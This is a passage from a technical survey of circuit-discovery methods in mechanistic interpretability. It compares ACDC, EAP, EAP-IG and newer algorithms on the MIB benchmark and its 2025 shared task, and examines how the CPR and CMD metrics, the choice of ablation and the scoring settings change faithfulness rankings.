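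These algorithms don't all have the same objective. According to Seth and colleagues, the EAP family and ACDC use the task's metric, IBCircuit optimizes its own combined loss, and CD-T optimizes no objective. Scoring all six by the task's metric would match the objective of the EAP family and ACDC but only partly match IBCircuit's. IBCircuit and CD-T also need only clean prompts, so a test that uses corrupted prompts for resample ablation would use a replacement that neither used during discovery.

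Circuit sizes are also hard to compare. IBCircuit selects individual neurons by default, CircuitKIT's ACDC selects whole components, and the original ACDC selects edges. Plotting all three against edge count would require a rule for converting neurons and components into edges, and the choice of rule could move a curve as much as a change of algorithm does.

CircuitKIT's ACDC may also use a different test from the original to decide which edges to remove. Seth and colleagues write that it removes an edge if the task's metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value, whereas the original compares each new circuit with the current one. "ACDC" can therefore refer to algorithms with different objectives, stopping rules and units.

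Seth and colleagues report that EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP give very stable circuits across new samples of prompts, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, because an algorithm would also look stable if it missed the same crucial edge on every sample, as EAP might on subject-verb agreement.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) measures agreement between circuits instead of faithfulness. It proposes a way to map the joint effects of groups of neurons, which ordinary circuits break down into separate edges, and tests it on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons that classify points in a plane by quadrant. It reports that the pairwise links in its maps agree with the circuits found by ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on the links that both kinds of map can represent. This agreement doesn't rank the three algorithms, and the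 networks are a much easier test than GPT-2 small, where the same algorithms differ widely at the same circuit size.

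## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its 2025 shared task

The studies up to 2024 used different prompts, models, circuit sizes and faithfulness scales, which makes their curves hard to compare. In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to hold these choices fixed. Its circuit localization track ranks discovery algorithms, and a second track compares ways of finding where a model stores a given variable. Later that year, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a shared task on the benchmark, in which outside teams competed with the published algorithms. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up and reports the results.

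### From edge scores to circuits

The track uses GPT-2 small and three newer models: Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The four tasks are IOI, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is already in the prompt (MCQA), and answering grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an Easy and a Challenge part. Mueller and colleagues kept only the model-task pairs where the model is right at least 75% of the time, which leaves 11 pairs, or 12 if addition and subtraction count separately. A further test uses InterpBench, the collection of models with built-in circuits.

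The amount of data varies a lot by task. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and two test sets of 1,000 prompts each, one public and one private. MCQA has only 110 training prompts and 50 in each test set, so small score differences on that task mean little. Only the leaderboard can score circuits on the private test sets, and the private IOI prompts contain names that don't occur in the public data.

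A team normally uploads one importance score per edge or node. The benchmark turns the scores into nine circuits that contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. Mueller and colleagues selected edges for their own baselines with the greedy search from Hanna and colleagues, which works backwards from the output. If an algorithm scores nodes instead of edges, each selected node counts as all its outgoing edges.

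To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark replaces the signal on everything outside it with activations from a fixed corrupted partner of each prompt. It reports faithfulness, $f(C)$, on Hanna and colleagues' scale, where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The underlying measure is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the corrupted prompt, so a circuit with a larger difference than the full model scores above 1.

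Algorithms may use any objective and any ablation to search for circuits, but the benchmark always evaluates the circuits with logit difference and resample ablation. It therefore can't show how a ranking would change under KL divergence.

### CPR and CMD

The benchmark summarizes each faithfulness curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model, then

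$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Higher CPR and lower CMD scores are better. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help the model do the task, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

Suppose two algorithms give circuits with these faithfulness values:

| Size of circuit | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
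|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Algorithm B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.865 for A and 1.42 for B. The area between the curve and 1 is 0.035 for A and 0.52 for B. B therefore ranks higher by CPR, and A ranks higher by CMD. The whole model scores 1 by definition, so B's curve must fall back to 1 as the circuit adds the components that B had left out.

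Such a disagreement requires a curve that rises above 1. If both curves stay below it, CMD is simply 1 minus CPR and the two scores must agree. More generally, any single family of circuits satisfies

$$\mathrm{CMD}\ \ge\ |1-\mathrm{CPR}|$$

because the area between the curve and 1 can't be smaller than the net difference between them.

MIB's published baselines break this rule. On IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP with mean ablation has a CPR of 0.29, which would require a CMD of at least 0.71, but its reported CMD is also 0.29. The two scores must therefore come from different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Signed ranking drops the negative heads, which raises the logit difference. The CPR and CMD results therefore differ in how edges are selected as well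 as in the evaluation metric.

Both scores give small circuits very little weight. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation as a trapezoidal rule over the nine sizes and the full model, on a linear axis. Under that rule, the circuit with 50% of the model has a weight of 0.4, the one with 20% has 0.2, and the five with 2% or less have about 0.03 combined. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits of 1% or 2%, so their results and MIB's concern almost entirely different parts of the curve.

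A linear axis also lets bad algorithms score above zero. Arora and colleagues note that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

### Results for the baselines

The two tables show results for the attribution methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on all 11 pairs. "Inputs" is the EAP-IG version from Hanna and colleagues, which blends the two prompts, and "activations" is the version from Samuel Marks and colleagues, which blends internal activations. The searches used resample ablation except in the mean-ablation column. The averages are simple means over the 11 rows. The first table shows CMD, where lower is better.

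| Task and model | Random | EAP, mean ablation | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
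| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The second table shows CPR, where higher is better. Its last column is for node attribution patching with integrated gradients (NAP-IG), which scores nodes instead of edges.

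| Task and model | EAP, mean ablation | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | NAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.76 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
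| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.33 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

EAP-IG on inputs has the best average in both tables, but its lead is much clearer by CPR. Among the algorithms in the table, it has the best CPR on seven of the 11 pairs of task and model and ties for the best on IOI in Qwen-2.5. NAP-IG beats it on MCQA in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and EAP-IG on activations beats it on ARC Easy in Gemma-2. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching of each edge scores 2.30 and EAP-IG on inputs scores 1.85, which agrees with what Hanna and colleagues found on that task.

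By CMD, EAP-IG on inputs is the sole winner only on MCQA with Gemma-2, where it leads by 0.01, and it ties for first on five other task-model pairs. Plain EAP scores better on MCQA with Llama-3.1 (0.09 against 0.14) and on ARC Challenge (0.18 against 0.22). EAP-IG's extra gradient steps improve CMD little on most pairs, but on IOI with Qwen-2.5 they cut it from 0.15 to 0.02.

CMD and CPR rank some pairs of algorithms differently. On MCQA with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and on ARC Challenge, EAP beats EAP-IG on inputs by CMD but loses to it by CPR. The ARC Challenge result, from a test set of 586 prompts, is better evidence than the Qwen-2.5 result on MCQA, where the CMD gap is only 0.01 and the test set has 50 prompts. On average, EAP also beats EAP-IG on activations by CMD (0.08 against 0.09) but does much worse by CPR (0.93 against 1.30). That reversal is mostly due to the poor CMD of EAP-IG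 on activations with Llama-3.1 on the two ARC tasks.

EAP-IG was designed to approximate exact patching, but on Qwen-2.5 it finds circuits with higher CPR. EAP-IG on inputs scores 1.63 on IOI and 1.16 on MCQA, compared with 1.21 and 0.85 for exact patching. Exact patching probably scores lower because it misses how edges work together. These results are a reason for caution about treating it as the standard that gradient methods should approach.

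### One algorithm, three discovery ablations

MIB includes the cleanest available test of how the ablation used in discovery affects the results. It runs EAP with three replacement values (the activation on the paired corrupted input, the mean, and the constant from optimal ablation) and evaluates all the resulting circuits with resample ablation.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, replaces a component $v$ with the constant that hurts the model least:

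$$a_v^*=\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_{v\leftarrow a}(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M_{v\leftarrow a}$ is the model with $v$ fixed at $a$ and $L$ is the loss. Like the mean, the constant is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about a particular one. Unlike the mean, it takes account of what later components do with the signal.

| Task and model | CMD: resample | CMD: mean | CMD: optimal | CPR: resample | CPR: mean | CPR: optimal |
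|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Resample ablation has the best CMD in all three rows and a better CMD than mean ablation on all 11 pairs. This is most likely because the benchmark always scores circuits with resampled activations, so discovery and evaluation use the same ablation. On IOI with GPT-2 small, switching EAP from resample to mean ablation raises its CMD nearly tenfold, while switching from EAP to EAP-IG leaves it unchanged to two decimal places.

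CPR gives a different order on IOI with Qwen-2.5, where mean and optimal ablation both score about 0.7 and resample ablation scores 0.26, no better than a random ordering. On IOI with Llama-3.1, mean ablation scores better than resample ablation by CPR (0.98 against 0.85) but worse by CMD. Using the same type of ablation for discovery and evaluation therefore usually helps, but not for every model, even on the same task.

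The order reverses again on InterpBench, though by small margins. The benchmark scores edges there by AUROC against the built-in circuit. EAP gets 0.78 with mean ablation, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with resample ablation. Among the baselines, EAP-IG on activations does best, at 0.81, and EAP-IG on inputs does worst, at 0.71. An algorithm's rank on the language-model tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rank on models with known circuits.

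For IOI and Greater-Than, Li and Janson plotted each discovery method's loss against the number of edges, with a separate plot for each ablation, so the replacement value changes in both discovery and evaluation. They also compared the losses under the different ablations with the algorithm fixed to UGS, a mask-learning method. They distinguish counterfactual ablation, which uses the paired prompt, from resample ablation, which uses some other prompt. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that a circuit works when everything else is held at its least harmful value. This is an easier condition than MIB's corrupted prompts, which push the model towards a specific wrong answer.

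### Missing algorithms

The shared-task tables have no rows for ACDC, HISP or subnetwork probing, and Edge Pruning appears only as part of two ensembles. Compute requirements probably explain most of these gaps, since ACDC is slow even on GPT-2 small and Edge Pruning needed many GPUs for a larger model.

Exact patching and EAP with optimal ablation have results only for GPT-2 small on IOI and for Qwen-2.5 on IOI and MCQA. Exact patching is slow, and optimal ablation needs a constant for every component before the search can start. MIB therefore mainly ranks gradient methods. It doesn't show whether ACDC, which came first on InterpBench in the study by Gupta and colleagues, would beat EAP-IG under the same conditions.

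The teams in the shared task also left many cells empty. Arad and colleagues caution that an empty cell doesn't necessarily mean a method needs a lot of compute, because a team may have lacked memory or GPUs before the deadline. The benchmark doesn't measure running time.

### The shared task

Three teams submitted eight methods in total to the circuit track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing algorithms, reasoning that each is biased towards different components. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. They also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum, but the plain mean worked best.

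The sequential ensemble by Mondorf and colleagues initializes Edge Pruning with scores from EAP-IG on inputs, much as Gu and colleagues did with EAP. It ranks the absolute scores within each layer and converts the ranks into starting probabilities that Edge Pruning will keep each edge. Training then takes 1,000 steps instead of the 3,000 that Bhaskar and colleagues used on GPT-2. Edge Pruning's masks lie between 0 and 1, so they have no sign, but MIB uses signed scores to build the circuits for CPR. Mondorf and colleagues therefore recovered the signs either from the original EAP-IG scores or from the gradient of a metric with respect to each mask. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

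They chose the training settings by minimizing CMD minus CPR on the validation set. If both scores came from the same circuits, this objective would penalize a curve for falling below 1 but not for rising above it. Raising a curve that is below 1 would improve both scores, while raising one already above 1 would increase both equally and leave the objective unchanged.

#### Gains under each score

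The table in the findings paper makes the entries look better than they are. Its caption says all scores are from the private test sets, but the baseline rows match the public results that Mueller and colleagues published. The table below uses the private scores that Mondorf and colleagues give for EAP-IG on inputs. Its last row is the entry from Nikankin and colleagues, which filters and selects edges differently.

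| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
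| Edge selection entry | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.55 |

The hybrid ensemble improves the average CPR by 0.24 and is ahead on all three pairs. It does not improve CMD. Mondorf and colleagues describe its average CMD of 0.03 as the lowest on the leaderboard, but EAP-IG's average also rounds to 0.03, and EAP-IG is better by 0.01 on both IOI pairs. The sequential ensemble has a better average CPR than EAP-IG and a worse average CMD. The parallel ensemble improves on IOI but loses so much on MCQA that its average CPR is the same as the baseline's, which doesn't fit the claim of consistent gains.

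Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they couldn't reproduce the published baselines exactly. Nikankin and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy. When they ran EAP-IG with greedy selection on the public IOI test set, they got a CPR of 2.49 for GPT-2 small, where Mueller and colleagues published 1.85, and 5.62 for Gemma-2, where the published figure is 3.20. Two runs of the same baseline can therefore differ by more than the gain from a new method, so only comparisons within one team's code are reliable.

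#### Filtering and selecting edges

Nikankin and colleagues mostly kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how the algorithm builds a circuit from them. They found that some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. Over ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges on IOI with GPT-2 small and 6.5% on MCQA with Qwen-2.5. Their bootstrapping filter resamples the training data ten times, calculates a confidence interval for each edge's score, and keeps an edge only if its whole interval lies on one side of a threshold.

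The second change sets a minimum share of positive edges in the circuit. It first selects the edges with the highest positive scores until they reach that share, then selects the rest by absolute score. This is meant to keep the absolute ranking that MIB uses for CMD from selecting too many negative edges.

The third replaces the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best set of yes-or-no choices under given constraints. Here it selects edges to maximize their total score, with a limit on their number. Every node in the circuit except the input and the output must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

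On the validation sets, whether bootstrapping appears to help can depend strongly on the score used to evaluate it. Each comparison uses the same base scores and greedy search.

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, with bootstrapping | CPR, greedy | CPR, with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
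| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

Bootstrapping improves CPR on all six pairs but worsens CMD on four of them. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, CMD becomes more than ten times as large. Nikankin and colleagues therefore combined integer programming with a minimum share of positive edges for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR.

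On the public test sets, each combination beat the greedy baseline on four of the six pairs, but the gains were modest. The largest improvement in CPR was on IOI with Qwen-2.5, from 2.27 to 2.51, and no improvement in CMD was larger than 0.003. On IOI with Gemma-2, both combinations were worse than the baseline. On the IOI validation sets, the minimum share of positive edges lowered the greedy search's CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.022 for Qwen-2.5, but raised it from 0.056 to 0.061 for Gemma-2. Adding the minimum share to integer programming made no difference on four of the six validation pairs.

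Integer programming achieved much higher total edge scores than greedy search, but its circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that EAP-IG's scores do not approximate the edges' true importance closely enough for better optimization to help much. Integer programming also scales poorly with the number of edges, which limits it to smaller models.

On the private test sets, their entry ties with EAP-IG on two of the three pairs by CMD and on one by CPR, and is behind on the others. Arad and colleagues judged its CMD scores especially strong by comparing them with the public baselines. The entry also produced the largest disagreement between CPR and CMD in the findings paper. On MCQA with Llama-3.1, its CPR is better than the baseline's (1.22 against 1.05), but its CMD is worse (0.45 against 0.14). Those baseline figures are from the public test set, but on the three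 pairs with both public and private figures, EAP-IG's CMD differed by at most 0.03 between the two sets.

The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. Their method did well on IOI with GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02, CPR 2.24) but badly on the same task with Qwen-2.5 (CMD 0.57, CPR 0.35). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. The private scores support a narrower conclusion, that the sequential and hybrid ensembles raised the average CPR, the other entries did not, and no entry clearly improved CMD.

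### The leaderboard in 2026

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported first place on the leaderboard for Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), with an average score of 5.6 on the secret test set against 1.95 for the runner-up. Like Edge Pruning, MAttr learns a mask by gradient descent, but it doesn't need a separate run for each circuit size. At every training step it picks a size $k$ at random and sets

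$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$$

where $s_i$ is the learned score of component $i$ and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$. Each component then carries a mixture of its normal and its corrupted signal in the proportion $\alpha_i$. One run gives a single ordering of the components, from which the benchmark can cut circuits of any size.

MAttr's training objective is very close to CPR, the metric used to rank it. Training maximizes the logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes drawn uniformly between one component and nearly all of them. CPR averages the normalized logit difference over the same linear scale of sizes. They differ mainly in that MAttr trains with partial masks, while the benchmark includes each component fully or not at all. No other algorithm in the comparison has a discovery objective that matches the metric so closely, which likely explains part of the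 gap between MAttr and the others.

A CPR of 5.6 also means that the circuits overshoot. By the inequality above, CMD for the same circuits, if calculated, would be at least 4.6 on average, compared with about 0.7 for a random ordering. Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR. Its logit difference is unbounded, so large values at some sizes can hide failures at others, and its linear axis favours large circuits. They therefore introduced a second score, compactness, which counts how often the right answer has the higher logit and averages over a logarithmic axis of sizes. A circuit can't exceed 100% on this score, and they report that MAttr does well on it too, so its advantage doesn't come only from overshooting.

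*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) tests MAttr under the other score. It also proposes JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. While it patches a set, it can hold some later components at their clean values, so that backup heads can't take over. Scoring components one at a time ranks the heads wrongly on IOI. In GPT-2 small, patching the backup Name Movers alone does more damage (0.74) than patching the main Name Movers alone (0.14), because the backups compensate for the main heads. With the later components held fixed, patching the main heads does more damage (1.16 versus 0.60).

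On MIB's public test sets, one untuned run of JuntaLearner scored better on CMD than the MAttr circuits released by Arora and colleagues, but MAttr stayed ahead on CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to overshoot, which they show for MAttr's curve on IOI with GPT-2 small. The result is unsurprising given the two objectives. MAttr looks for components that give a high logit difference when everything else is ablated, while JuntaLearner usually looks for components whose removal lowers the logit difference. The second objective does not reward a circuit for exceeding the model's own performance.

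Other new results also differ in which score they report. *Matryoshka attribution* uses CPR as its main measure, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its tests on Llama-3.1. Those tests replace the gradients in MIB's EAP and EAP-IG with gradients from a modified model. Results that report only CPR can't be ranked together with results that report only CMD.

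CMD does not solve the problem of circuit size either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, measured at MIB's ten circuit sizes. The first recovers the behaviour with few components, while the second recovers it only at larger sizes and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rate the second curve as better. Their alternative metric, the circuit recognition score, rates the first as better because it takes the area on a logarithmic size axis, where small circuits count for more.

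## Scoring the same circuits under different settings

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares different circuits under fixed scoring. Other researchers have kept the circuits fixed and changed only how they score them. Miller and colleagues (2024) did this for circuits found by hand, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) did it for circuits from four algorithms.

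### The hand-found IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they mean-ablated whole nodes. They ablated every head outside the circuit, and also the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and recalculated the percentage for the same circuit.

| Change in the scoring | Effect on the percentage recovered |
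|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, but the difference is significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts for mean ablation | Higher |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

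The test that best matches the circuit's definition ablates edges at the token positions the circuit specifies. The median score in that test is well over 100%, so the circuit usually has a larger logit difference than the full model. One possible reason is that node ablation leaves each circuit head connected to every later component in the circuit, while edge ablation cuts the connections that the circuit doesn't include. If some of those connections strengthen the negative heads, cutting them would raise the logit difference.

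A score of 95% for a new algorithm's circuit under edge ablation wouldn't show that it is better than the hand-found circuit, because the hand-found circuit also scores higher under edge ablation. Studies often differ in such settings. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same settings.

Moving from nodes to edges raised the IOI circuit's score but lowered the Docstring circuit's score under resample ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the Docstring circuit by running the model on corrupted prompts and restoring the clean activations of the circuit's nodes, which lets the clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit. They counted how often the right argument name had the highest logit. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, and found a much lower score with resampled activations and a higher one with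 mean activations. A change in scoring therefore doesn't shift all circuits in the same direction, though this isn't a rank reversal, because the two circuits come from different tasks and models.

The circuit for naming an athlete's sport had 0% accuracy under resample ablation and much higher accuracy under mean ablation. The researchers who found it were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't contradict their claim.

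### How many edges the test keeps

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar choice in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used ACDC with KL divergence and resample ablation to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a token from earlier in a meaningless sequence. The circuits were scored by accuracy in two ways. Edge-level scoring kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. Source-level scoring kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge.

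Source-level scoring raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It tests a much larger circuit than the one ACDC returned, although the reported number of edges stays the same. It can also hide a difference between algorithms, because it could give a high score both to an algorithm that finds the right edges and to one that finds only the right components.

The extra edges helped on the copying task, but the IOI circuit found by hand scored lower when the test kept all the connections between its nodes. The measures also differ, since accuracy can't exceed 100% but the share of logit difference recovered can.

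### Percentages and small denominators

The last row of the IOI table is about arithmetic. Let $c_i$ be the circuit's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $m_i$ the model's. Wang and colleagues' order, averaging before dividing, gives

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i}=\sum_i\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\cdot\frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

The right-hand side is an average of the single-prompt percentages, weighted by the model's logit difference on each prompt. Dividing first and then averaging gives every prompt the same weight. The choice between the two methods can reverse the ranking of two circuits, as in this invented example with two prompts.

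| | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Average, then divide | Divide, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit A | 4.5 | 0.1 | 84% | 55% |
| Circuit B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 85% |

When the model's logit difference is close to zero, the percentage recovered on a single prompt can be very large. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 4 reaches 20,000% if the model's is 0.02. Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

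Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the most extreme values say little about the circuit. They measured unfaithfulness as

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the task measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, using CEAP, their own variant of EAP-IG. Since each circuit was made for its own prompt, a high score couldn't come from averaging over dissimilar prompts. Most prompts still had low unfaithfulness, while one scored about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had scored 0.267, and some larger circuits scored around 80.

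The task measure was a probability difference, which lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's output can differ from the model's by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is therefore possible only if $Q_{\text{model}}$ is at most 2/80, or 0.025, which means the model itself hardly distinguished the clean prompt from the corrupted one. Prompts on which the model behaved weakly had the largest unfaithfulness, but when Wu and colleagues removed the denominator and measured only the gap between the circuit and the model, these prompts tended to have the smallest gaps. The result held across templates for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

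The denominator may be only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that importance is spread over more edges on prompts where the model's behaviour is weak, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. They recommend treating these prompts more leniently when scoring a whole set. Averaging before dividing already does this, but it also hides failures on those prompts.

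KL divergence has no such denominator, but Wu and colleagues found that it became infinite when some probabilities in Pythia-160M were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

### Equal-sized circuits from four algorithms

Geng and colleagues matched every algorithm's circuit to the size of the task's reference circuit, so that no circuit could score higher just by having more edges. They used 14 tasks, four in pretrained models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and Acronym, in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym) and ten in InterpBench models with built-in circuits. The reference circuits had 963 edges for IOI, 235 for Greater-Than, 24 for Docstring, eight heads for Acronym, and 72 to 587 edges for the InterpBench models.

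The sizes of the InterpBench circuits depend on the same choice that Bayat Makou and colleagues examined. InterpBench defines its circuits by nodes, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. In one model, this increased the number of edges from the 30 listed to 587. Geng and colleagues checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals under all three ablations.

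#### How they found the circuits

EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP each ran 30 times on each task, with 100 prompts per run and a 30-minute limit. This gave 1,680 circuits. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits contain the edges with the highest absolute scores. For ACDC, the algorithm's deletions were replayed until the circuit had the required size. The Edge-SP circuits contain the edges with the highest mask parameters.

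These settings may have put some algorithms at a disadvantage. Edge-SP trained for at most 300 steps, a tenth of the number Bhaskar and colleagues used for Edge Pruning on GPT-2. When Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC on 200 IOI prompts, it took hours, so the 30-minute limit may have cut some of its runs short.

It is also puzzling that EAP found good circuits on eight of the ten InterpBench models, because Geng and colleagues used KL divergence for the attribution methods there, and its gradient is zero on a clean run. Either the code took the gradient somewhere other than the clean run, or rounding errors left tiny gradients that carried enough information, which is conceivable in models where edges outside the circuit have almost no effect. For the pretrained models, the description of the discovery settings gives the 30 integration steps for EAP-IG but no objective for either method.

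#### Held-out results by algorithm

Geng and colleagues measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, and called this measure $Q$. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the predicted year was later than the start year. They used resample ablation, taking the replacement values from three different prompts in turn. The table shows the mean $Q$ for each algorithm, and its last row is a simple average over the ten InterpBench models.

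| Task | Reference circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.00% | 90.47% | 98.07% | 94.72% | 85.58% |
| Greater-Than | 99.67% | 95.79% | 99.70% | 98.69% | 99.79% |
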